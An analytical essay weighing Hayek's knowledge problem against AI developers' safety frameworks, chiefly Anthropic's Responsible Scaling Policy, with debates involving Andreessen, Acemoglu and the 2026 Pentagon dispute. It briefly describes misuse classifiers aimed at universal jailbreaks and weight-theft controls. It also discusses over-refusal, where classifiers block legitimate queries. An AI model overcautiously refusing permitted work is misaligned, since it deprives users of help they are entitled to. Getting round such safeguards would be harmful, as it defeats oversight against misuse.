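# Hayek's Knowledge Problem and AI Companies' Own Safety Policies

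## What is the knowledge problem, and what is a company safety framework?

The knowledge problem is the claim that no single mind or authority has the knowledge needed to direct a complex society. It was made famous by Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an economist of the Austrian school who won the Nobel Prize in 1974. He argued that the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, many of whom never write them down. He used the claim mainly against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy under one plan.

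A safety framework is a policy in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it will identify and manage severe risks from those models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, and other developers soon followed. Typically, the company promises to put a stated precaution in place if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability. This promise is partly a forecast and partly a plan, so Hayek's argument seems to apply to it, though it is much less obvious whether the argument supports or weakens the case for such policies.

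### The argument of 1945

Around 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a society without prices could not sustain a division of labor as extensive as the modern one. Socialist economists, Oscar Lange among them, derided the claim at first but later tried to answer it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economists had misdescribed the problem a planner faces.

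Economists, Hayek wrote, start from someone who already knows every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. For such a person, finding the best use of resources is a matter of pure logic. Economists had worked out that the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods (how much of one would just make up for losing a little of the other) must be the same in all their uses. Suppose a cannery would give up two kilos of steel for one more kilo of tin, while a foundry would give up a kilo of tin for one kilo of steel. If the cannery trades the foundry one and a half kilos of steel for a kilo of tin, both are better off, so the original arrangement cannot have been the best one.

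No one in any society knows all this. Separate people each hold bits of the knowledge, which are incomplete and often contradictory. For Hayek, the real problem was therefore how to use knowledge that nobody has as a whole, and economists who assume a single all-knowing mind leave that problem out.

To Hayek, anyone who decides how to use resources is planning, so he objected only to some answers about who should plan, not to planning itself. Under central planning, one authority plans for everybody, while under competition, many people plan separately for themselves. He also mentioned a middle option, delegating planning to organized industries, which he equated with monopoly and said few people like when they see it. He compared these systems by how fully each uses the knowledge people already have.

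The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek allowed that a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position to command the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But there is also knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Examples of people who have it are a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who deals almost entirely in temporary opportunities, and someone who has noticed a machine standing idle. Almost everybody knows something of this sort that nobody else knows, and society benefits from it only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it or takes an active part in them.

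Hayek's concession about experts matters for AI because much of what a developer needs to know about safety is scientific. Biologists and engineers can teach one another general knowledge, such as how to test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, or how to train a program to recognize dangerous requests. But Hayek added that someone still has to pick the right experts, and that even then science covers only a small part of the wider problem. AI developers also need knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which trick users have found this week to get around a restriction, or which internal tool has a security hole that only its maintainer knows about. The concession therefore weakens the case against having experts direct AI safety, but doesn't defeat it.

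Hayek thought that statistics, by their nature, could not give a planner the local facts. To count things, a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and any of those differences may settle a decision. A count of ten thousand roof tiles in a district, for example, doesn't show that half of them are cut off by a flooded river. Local facts also go out of date. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that production keeps flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver.

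So the decision must go to what Hayek called the "man on the spot". That solves only part of the problem, because the man on the spot knows his own workshop but very little about the rest of the economy, where almost anything might affect what he ought to do. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he explained using the example of tin.

Suppose a new use for tin turns up somewhere, or a source of tin disappears. Hayek thought it very significant that it does not matter which. Tin becomes more expensive relative to other goods, so its users have a reason to use less. The few who know about the new demand move tin toward it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made from any of them. Without anyone issuing an order, tens of thousands of people end up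 using less tin for a reason that perhaps a handful of them know.

Hayek called this a marvel, and admitted choosing the word to shock readers out of their complacency. He granted that the adjustments fall short of the economist's ideal and that the system works less well as prices grow more rigid. He even thought it conceivable that a single mind with all the information could reach the same result. But he argued that no such mind exists, and that nobody had yet designed an alternative that left people as free to choose their pursuits and to use their own knowledge and skill.

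### Organizations and spontaneous orders

Companies seem an awkward case for this argument because they plan from the top but operate in a market. Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, distinguished an organization from a spontaneous order. Someone arranges an organization deliberately, according to a plan, as in a firm or government agency. A spontaneous order forms when many people follow common rules while each responds to circumstances that only he or she knows. Language and the division of labor in a market formed this way, without a designer. Hayek compared a spontaneous order to a crystal, which a chemist cannot build molecule by molecule. The chemist can create the conditions in which the crystal will form, but cannot control where each molecule ends up. Firms are elements of the larger spontaneous order, and Hayek regarded deliberate arrangement as indispensable inside them.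 Even there, he expected managers to rely more on rules than on specific commands, because they want their staff to use knowledge that the managers lack. He thought it could never make sense for an authority to issue direct commands to the members of a spontaneous order, because it does not know their circumstances.

### One commitment, from threshold to revision

Safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay releasing the model, or even developing it further, until they are. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when, or whether, AI will become dangerous can agree on the promise. The safeguards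 are required as soon as a model has the capability, and until then the company is committed to little more than some testing.

Karnofsky works through the example of AI help with chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone who can use the model.

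The commitment needs a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company names in advance. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets one for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. People could easily disagree about what counts as "significantly". Karnofsky's version is more precise. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and asks whether the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses if it can replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom only a few hundred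 exist.

Then someone has to find out whether a given model is over the line. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would consist of asking novices to build and release a weapon. Karnofsky describes several stand-ins:

- Evaluators can set volunteers laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the real ones but involve a harmless substitute.
- They can have a human expert play the part of a future model and answer novices' questions by chat, which shows where novices get stuck and how much an adviser helps.
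- Most often, at least in 2024, they simply gave the model questions about biology and chemistry.

The question sets are cheap, but only a poor score supports a conclusion, which is that the model probably cannot advise on a weapon. A model that scores well may still be of no use in a laboratory. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it has memorized the answers.

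Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not determined whether the model needed the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level 3"). It activated them anyway, because its policy at the time called for them whenever it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The company was still uncertain in February 2026. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive trial with real laboratory work also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The admission deserves some weight, because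 companies do not usually advertise that their own tests are inconclusive. However, the same post explained why Anthropic was giving up some of its earlier commitments, and it gave this ambiguity as one of the reasons.

Anthropic guards against misuse with classifiers, separate programs that monitor what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get long chains of dangerous instructions out of a model. They are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up. The company also described more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run it without any restrictions. One control requires two people to authorize access to the weights. Another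 limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would give the security team time to notice.

Anthropic's commitment on chemical and biological weapons is fairly firm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, lists maintaining at least ASL-3 protections among the things Anthropic commits to whatever its competitors do. The more demanding standard, a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it. It now promises to delay development of highly capable models only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have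 a comparable model, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Nearly all the decision-makers work for the company. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up as a check on its own governance. The Board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose similar risks anyway. Outside review is compulsory if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out important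 information. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Revision follows a similar route. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the Board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text with a log of the changes. There have been nine versions since September 2023, and on December 2, 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the latest. Some changes came from ordinary experience. The first version called for testing every three months, and Anthropic (2026) admits in its online version history that it finished one round three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months because rushing made the testing worse. Anthropic also redefined the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In July it reworked the threshold for AI that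 automates AI research, conceding that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Other developers filled in the same outline differently. When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and allowed itself to release only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind named its thresholds but would decide later which safeguards to use for each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies share features such as oversight mechanisms and a procedure for updates. It also found substantial differences. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while NVIDIA and Cohere put more emphasis on domain-specific risks.

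### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Companies wrote the first of these policies voluntarily. By the time of Karnofsky's primer, three leading developers had published relatively detailed policies, and sixteen companies had said they intended to have something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave low marks to the twelve published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not determine whether the company had kept them. A developer that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median score.

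Some governments now require frameworks. According to Anthropic's February post, frontier developers must write and publish them under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", in part because some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents.

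### Two ways to apply Hayek

On one view, safety frameworks are what Hayek's argument recommends. The developer is Hayek's "man on the spot". Its engineers see how a model behaves in training, its security staff see what attackers try, and it knows what each safeguard costs to run. A regulator would learn these things late and in summary, if at all. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it, and companies choose differently, so they can copy what works for others. Competition thus reveals facts that no committee could have known beforehand. A company can also rewrite a bad rule within months, as Anthropic has repeatedly done. Karnofsky described this work as "experimenting and prototyping" and expected that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could soon look ill-conceived. On this view, anyone who takes dispersed knowledge seriously should prefer many such small experiments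 to one large plan.

The rival view is that a safety framework is itself a plan of the kind Hayek warned against, built on guesses about machines that do not exist yet. The company has to say in advance which abilities will prove dangerous, how to recognize them and what will contain them, whereas Hayek thought people could predict only the general pattern of events. Karnofsky concedes that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. Yet after publishing its guesses, a company hires staff, builds systems and may hold back products based on them. A few executives and their chosen experts then decide what millions of people may do with a general-purpose tool, although only those people know what they wanted it for. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers may occasionally affect legitimate queries, and no expert at the company can know what each person lost by being refused.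 When legislators model laws on such policies, a mistake that one company could have quietly dropped becomes a rule for all of them.

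## Who uses Hayek in arguments about AI, and against whom?

Writers on AI often cite Hayek, mostly against government. A few cite him against caution in general, and a few against the power of the largest technology companies. Hardly anyone asks what his argument implies for the rules AI developers write for themselves. The clearest exception seems to be a student essay from March 2026, which sides with the developer. No one seems to have published the opposite charge, that a developer with a safety framework repeats the central planner's mistake. Anyone who wants to examine that charge has to assemble it from arguments about other subjects, so it matters what each writer was criticizing.

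### Legislators and agencies

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gives the fullest recent version of the case against government in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that a legislature would need two kinds of knowledge to write a good statute on a new technology. To regulate self-driving cars, for instance, it would need to understand sensors and software, which is hard but conceivable. It would also need to know how people in different towns treat traffic norms, how much risk each of them will accept, what they would give up for convenience, and what the local roads are like.

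A government with excellent AI would still lack facts it needs, because nobody can collect them all and some don't exist until people have to choose. Dickinson, who had recently bought a house, gives the example of fire insurance. The right amount of cover depends on how the house is built, how fast the local fire department arrives and how much risk the owner can stand. Nobody, including Dickinson, knew the right amount until the moment of decision.

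Dickinson doubts that lawmakers can count on the scientific half. Official advice on alcohol has moved from praising moderate drinking as good for the heart to warning about cancer, and after at least a century of interest, researchers still disagree about whether a little does good, harm or neither. Lawmakers know far less about generative AI. When they legislate anyway, their statutes "ossify guesses into rules and punish deviation". Several American states now restrict deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Dickinson says no one knows whether stopping some deceptive political advertisements is worth losing parodies that people never publish for fear of being sued.

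The alcohol example gives Dickinson's argument less support than it needs. Governments that can't tell whether a glass of wine is healthy still forbid drunk driving and the sale of alcohol to children, and few people think those rules require impossible knowledge. Not knowing what is best for each person is a much stronger objection to detailed rules than to a few crude ones. Dickinson would partly agree, since the article's alternative to new statutes is for courts to apply existing general law to AI case by case, using the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm.

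Much of this complaint depends on coercion. People must obey a statute even if they think it is mistaken, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own policy and its competitors can ignore it. Dickinson also says the most relevant knowledge is held by companies, including how users behave, how engineers adjust a system after release and how the firm makes trade-offs. So far, these points seem to support letting developers write their own rules.

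Dickinson warns that dominant companies like to promote their internal practices to lawmakers as "best practices" or "responsible tech", knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. The main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed it through to head off a ballot initiative funded by a real-estate developer, and they relied in part on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. The state attorney general's office later expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. The worry is about incentives, because a company might have excellent rules for its own models and still have bad motives for wanting everyone else to follow them.

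In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, a 2026 op-ed from the International Center for Law & Economics, Depp argues more bluntly that no government could regulate AI well, and complains that Washington debates only who should do it. Depp's reasons are that regulators don't know enough "to determine what AI should become" and that, even if they did, politics would gradually turn limited oversight into extensive control. But some rules need much less knowledge than that. For example, a rule that two people must authorize access to a model's weights doesn't require anyone to determine what AI should become.

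According to the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group that publicized the op-ed, Depp regards uncertainty as an inherent feature of innovation that better data will not remove. Depp therefore rejects the assumption that "regulators, experts, and government agencies" can foresee the risks of AI years ahead. Depp's stated question is whether government can regulate AI, so it would be wrong to list Depp as a critic of company frameworks. But a reader can fairly extend the argument to AI companies, which also employ experts. If nobody can foresee the risks, a company that names a dangerous capability in advance is guessing as much as an agency would be.

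Dickinson also draws on Adam Thierer, a policy analyst known for defending decentralized governance of technology. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer argued that people innovate less when fear of hypothetical worst cases guides public policy. He later wrote with Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Huddleston Skees about "soft law", meaning guidance, standards and codes of conduct that lack the force of legislation. A voluntary safety framework looks more like soft law than like the public policy Thierer criticized, though it also starts from worst cases.

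In 2025 Thierer and Kevin Frazier counted about a thousand AI bills introduced in American legislatures in four months, and urged Congress to take preemption seriously, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. This is awkward for Thierer, because fifty states trying different rules is also a form of decentralized experiment. The best reply is probably that developers sell the same model nationwide, so the rules of different states pile up on one product instead of competing with each other. That may well be right, but decentralizing decisions among governments can still conflict with decentralizing them among companies, and a general preference for decentralization doesn't settle which should give way.

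These authors are not entirely independent of one another. Dickinson thanks participants in a 2025 fellows' meeting at the center that published Depp's op-ed. Not everyone in the tradition expects undirected development to turn out well. *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* uses Austrian arguments for decentralized coordination but also draws on research into "perverse emergent orders", harmful patterns that nobody designed.

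### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has a much wider target. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "Hayek's Knowledge Problem overwhelms any centralized economic system". He argues that the real information is at the edges, with the people closest to the buyer, and that people at the center know nothing. He later says he believes in local knowledge and in letting "the people with actual information" decide. Under the heading "The Enemy", he describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralization against technology and says its names have included "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual term for preventing abuse of an online service.

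A reader who meets both passages in one document may assume that the first supports the second. For that to work, the argument would have to run like this:

1. An authority that directs an economy from the center lacks the knowledge held by people at the edges.
2. A company that manages the risks of its own product is such an authority, or needs the same knowledge.
3. Therefore the company's risk management will fail for the reason Hayek gave.

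Andreessen asserts the first step but never argues for the second, more controversial one, that a firm restraining itself counts as a planner. Parts of his manifesto count against that second step. He believes in market discipline, under which a seller who loses customers either changes or goes out of business, and a developer whose model refuses too many harmless requests faces that pressure. He also places knowledge at the edge, and the employees who read reports of abuse every morning are about as close to the edge as anyone in the company. By his own account, he ought to trust them more than he trusts a distant critic of their work.

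Andreessen gives other reasons for disliking restraint. He thinks many of the ideas on his list derive from communism, and that the precautionary principle would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. He also writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This last claim bears on safety frameworks, since an if-then commitment may require a company to delay a model. But it isn't Hayek's argument and is hard to reconcile with it. To be sure that every delay leads to more deaths on balance, Andreessen would have to know what millions of people would have done with the delayed model, including the few who would have used it to hurt someone. He has little basis for that confidence if, as he believes, no central authority has such knowledge.

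Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) offers a milder reading. It points out that Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics and that he sits on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust-and-safety workforce. It takes the quotation marks around the terms as a hint that he didn't object to the concepts themselves. If so, the two passages don't conflict, but then the manifesto doesn't object to a company managing its own risks. Andreessen published it less than a month after the first version of Anthropic's policy, and he doesn't mention that policy or any like it.

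Andreessen lists Hayek among the patron saints of techno-optimism. The political scientist Henry Farrell questions this choice in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), replying that Hayek fiercely attacked an earlier faith like Andreessen's. The followers of the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon wanted an elite to remake society on scientific lines, and Hayek mocked their creed as the "religion of the engineers". In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, written for *The Economist*, Farrell adds that Saint-Simon had wanted a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct scientific progress. Farrell thinks Andreessen has revived the creed with markets in place of the state. He argues that both versions use a glorious future to brush aside present disagreements and treat people who resist a small, self-appointed elite as enemies of progress.

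Farrell argues that Andreessen has taken up one part of Hayek and ignored another, not simply that he has misread him, as the "true prophet" of Farrell's title suggests. He credits the political theorist Corey Robin with noticing that Hayek also gave rich elites a crucial role in guiding a system that looks decentralized. Founders with plans to reshape the world can find support in that idea.

Farrell's reply is about who gets to decide. It doesn't discuss the knowledge problem, so it doesn't supply the missing premise. One detail from the *Economist* article comes closer. Farrell reports that the musician Grimes called for a council of the heads of leading AI companies, and others who understand the technology, to set AI policy. A single council with authority over all AI would resemble what Hayek criticized far more than one company's rules for its own models do.

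Kevin Munger's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023) challenges the manifesto's use of the word "centralized". Munger writes that the sentence about Hayek is true only on a "vapid definition" of the word, because large hierarchical firms already organize much of a market economy, as the economists Ronald Coase and Herbert Simon observed. Munger does not want to defend Soviet planning, but if the people running centralized organizations always knew nothing, the same would be true of most people's employers.

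### Concentrated companies

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later won the Nobel Prize, used Hayek to argue for regulation in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He noted that opponents of regulation had relied on Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* for decades. He read the paper as a call for decentralization in general, and he thought the companies now doing the centralizing were Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google. He thought language models might by their nature need a high degree of centralization, and he could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same one. He concluded that anyone who wants to keep decisions decentralized may now have to favor regulation.

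Acemoglu uses the term "AI socialism" for a separate debate about whether an AI could collect and process enough information to run a planned economy. He sets this debate aside, and its outcome would not settle whether developers should restrain their models. But his reasons for setting it aside are relevant because they concern power as well as knowledge. He points out that Stalin had enough information in the early 1930s. Stalin used it to extract as much grain as possible from Ukraine, and five million people died. Better-informed planners would not have prevented that famine, and a well-informed AI company could likewise put its knowledge to bad use.

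Acemoglu moves too quickly from companies gathering information to companies directing people's decisions. Hayek objected to an authority that makes other people's decisions without knowing their circumstances. A company that trains a model on a huge quantity of text has gathered information, but its users still decide what to do with the answers. A stronger version of the argument is that if everyone habitually consults the same model, fewer people may act on what only they know. That could be true, but the essay offers no evidence for it. More than two companies also ended up competing, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

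Acemoglu's remedy also requires knowledge, because officials who want to decentralize the industry would have to work out which rules do so and which protect the incumbents. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) makes a related objection to an earlier Acemoglu essay, *Harms of AI*. It argues that central regulation disregards the dispersed knowledge of everyone in AI's global production chain, and its title borrows Hayek's term for the belief that people can deliberately design a social order. Dickinson shares Acemoglu's fear of entrenched technology companies but draws the opposite lesson, because he expects those companies to write the regulations.

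All three cite Hayek's insight about dispersed knowledge, but they differ mostly over whether they fear large companies or the state more. Hayek's argument can't settle that by itself. Acemoglu doesn't discuss safety frameworks, but his worry weakens one point in their favor, which is that each framework binds only the company that wrote it. That limit is reassuring when there are many companies, but if two or three supplied most of the world's AI, each one's private rules would govern a great many people.

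At least one AI company has used Hayek to argue against centralizing intelligence. DBx (2026), a blogger at the economics site Cafe Hayek, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026 on the company Thinking Machines. The company wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and belongs to the people who acquired it through their work. It added that anyone who tries to gather such knowledge for a centralized intelligence faces the same difficulty. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in criticizing a rival approach, but its argument is closer to Hayek's original than Acemoglu's version is, because it concerns knowledge that people never write down. The quoted passage is about making AI useful and does not discuss safety.

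### The Pentagon and Anthropic's own judgment

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed about how the military should be allowed to use Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) says the dispute began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. The contract at first required the Pentagon to follow Anthropic's Usage Policy like any other customer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace the policy with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill with no human in the loop, but the Pentagon refused.

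According to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave Anthropic an ultimatum to accept the terms or risk losing the contract, being labeled a supply-chain risk, or facing compulsion under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to cooperate. On February 27, Hegseth announced the label, which no American company had received before. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* reports that President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and claimed to have secured every safety term that Anthropic had sought, according to Kat Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

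*The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026), the student essay, applies Hayek to this episode. Engineers and safety researchers know how their models fail, which kinds of misuse are likely and where current systems are weak. The student argues that no official can compress that knowledge into a phrase like "all lawful uses", because a use can be legal and still technically reckless. The student concludes that the Pentagon was replacing the company's continuing tests with a blanket order from people who understood the system less well. The essay also answers the objection that war needs central direction, replying that the state may pass laws and prohibit dangerous uses but should not use an ultimatum to make one company abandon its safety judgments.

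This is a reasonable use of Hayek, but it covers only part of the dispute. Anthropic probably knew more than the Pentagon about whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets without supervision, which is partly a technical question. But knowing how models fail gives engineers no special authority on whether a government should conduct mass surveillance of its citizens, which is not a technical question. The disputed limits also came from the Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do, and not from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds. The episode is therefore weak evidence about safety frameworks in particular.

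The military has local knowledge too. An intelligence analyst knows things about a mission that nobody at Anthropic could know, and a fixed list of forbidden uses does not account for them. Hayek's argument can therefore support the customer as easily as the supplier. It is strongest against the government's penalties on a supplier for declining its terms. An expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) noted that the Pentagon could have terminated the contract or invited new bids. Either course would have let both sides act on what they knew, without penalties.

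The student turns to Marx, arguing that Hayek paid too little attention to the power that private firms can accumulate. The essay ends by recommending general rules, made democratically, that forbid the most dangerous uses and leave technical judgment to experts. Marx may help diagnose the problem, but Hayek's own distinction between general rules and specific commands leads to much the same remedy. In 2026 those rules were missing. The Oxford comment found that existing law left significant gaps on domestic AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the government could not close them through its purchasing contracts. Anthropic's policy had been filling some of those gaps, but only for customers who agreed to it.

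## Is a company that restrains itself a central planner?

Andreessen never argued that a company managing its own risks counts as a planner. A company with a safety framework certainly plans, but in Hayek's sense of the word, so does the shipper with half-empty holds. Hayek objected to one authority planning for everybody, not to planning itself. Whether Anthropic's executives are central planners therefore depends on whom they plan for, not on whether they plan or how well they do it.

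Hayek's 1964 essay, which treats firms as arranged parts of a larger order that nobody arranged, also helps identify the kind of rules in a safety framework. In an organization, he wrote, rules regulate how people perform their assigned tasks and vary with each person's position, while the rules of a free society have to be general and leave individuals to create their own positions. Anthropic's policy consists mostly of rules for an organization. An instruction to its Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, would not apply in a company that has no such officer.

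### Why anyone works under a manager

If prices coordinate people as well as Hayek thought, why do so many people work under a manager's direction? The economist Ronald Coase raised this puzzle in 1937. His answer, as Langlois summarizes it in *Orders and Organizations*, was that using the price system has a cost, so people sometimes do better to carry out a transaction inside a firm. Langlois thinks Coase mainly had in mind better coordination and more flexibility when circumstances change. Most economists who later took up the idea wrote instead about conflicts of interest. For example, a partner may slack because nobody can cheaply measure the work, or may demand a larger share once the other partner has bought equipment that is useless elsewhere.

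Langlois illustrates the coordination story with Ford. Early American carmakers bought nearly all their parts from other firms and only assembled the cars. After Ford introduced the moving assembly line, it could make parts much more cheaply than buy them. Ford was still developing the new method and couldn't quickly explain some of the know-how to a supplier, so it made the parts itself. In the early 1980s, by contrast, IBM's internal controls were too slow for the personal computer market, so it exempted a small group from them, and the group built its PC almost entirely from parts that other companies already sold.

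AI developers face a similar choice about safety work. A company can hire outsiders to test a finished model, much as IBM bought parts, because the test doesn't require reorganizing the rest of the business. Training a model so that people can still follow its reasoning is more like the assembly line, because it affects much of the company's other work and the method changes from month to month. So a developer has an ordinary economic reason to direct much of its safety work from inside. Coase's theory explains why a company would do this work itself, but it doesn't show that the company will do it well.

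Langlois also concludes that planning inside firms doesn't contradict Hayek. Hayek argued that prices can coordinate many people's different plans, not that they must always be the better way to carry out one specific plan. Langlois notes a contrary argument in the literature, but his reading fits the 1964 essay well.

### How a developer differs from a planning board

If a national board barred every AI model from answering questions about virology, a researcher who thought the ban foolish could not switch to a model that would answer. A single developer's ban leaves its rivals free to set a different rule, and they may do so. The Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI in early 2026, but OpenAI claimed to have secured the same safety terms, so the episode is better evidence that a customer can change suppliers than that it can get different rules by doing so.

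A company also learns from customers who leave. Hayek thought that only in a competitive industry, where managers spend much of their energy keeping costs down, could people see how much day-to-day adjustment a business needs. A developer whose filters block chemistry homework will lose some subscribers and may find out why. A board with no competitors can refuse the same homework for years without that warning. But customers notice refusals more easily than missing safeguards. They can't see, for example, whether two people had to authorize access to the model's weights. Lost sales are therefore much more likely to correct too much caution than too little.

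The remaining difference from a central planner is that a company's framework binds only its own staff. Its refusals affect users, but each is still a seller declining a sale. A locksmith who won't teach lock-picking to strangers may turn away someone with an excellent reason to learn but, unlike a central planner, doesn't tell other locksmiths what to teach.

### When a few companies lead

This is less reassuring when only a handful of companies can build the best models. Most dissatisfied customers can't train a frontier model themselves, so they depend on existing developers disagreeing about what to refuse. If five developers all refuse the same request, the customer is no better off than if a central planning board had refused it, even if the developers never discussed it. Hayek also disliked planning by organized industries, but that criticism applies only if the companies are organized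 in some way.

A more serious difficulty arises if the leading companies stop selling their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some imagine that outsiders would then benefit through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

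If a developer kept its general-purpose model to itself and offered only selected products, it would lose much of the information that comes from sales, because customers can't abandon a product they were never offered. Its managers would also have to decide which problems to use the model on. A shipper who could buy the model could try using it to fill half-empty holds without explaining the shipping trade to anyone, but under this arrangement someone at the company would have to think of shipping first. This is very close to Hayek's complaint about planners, and it would apply even though the company governed only its own employees.

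The complaint doesn't show that the company should release the model. If the employees who favor withholding it are right that nobody can control it, withholding it is worth the shipper's lost opportunity. As long as at least one capable rival can still decide to sell, the result is much less centralized than a planning board. But a developer that restrains itself comes closer to being a planner as the number of such rivals falls.

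### Who is on the spot inside a company?

The case for company frameworks treats the developer as Hayek's "man on the spot". However, a developer may have thousands of employees, and the employee who notices something odd about a model rarely decides whether to release it. Hayek's point that planners depend on knowledge first held by "somebody else" therefore also applies inside the company.

Hayek wrote that a whole society organized under one plan would depend on a single mind and become very primitive. He expected firms to work differently, with managers relying on rules so that staff could use their own knowledge. In the most complex organizations, he thought, specific decisions would settle little more than who does which job. Rules would govern how people do those jobs and leave the details to each person.

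*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) summarizes a 1995 argument by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling about what this implies for managers. They concluded that a company should give decision-making authority to whoever has the relevant "specific knowledge", meaning knowledge that is hard to pass on to someone else. This creates a problem of control, because that person may not want what the owners want.

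Anthropic's procedure mostly moves knowledge up to the executives who decide, instead of moving authority down to the specialists who draft the Risk Report. There is good reason for this, since a release affects the whole company and no specialist sees all of it. But the specialists can pass on only what they can put in a report. An evaluator may feel uneasy after weeks of working with a model and be unable to express that as a score.

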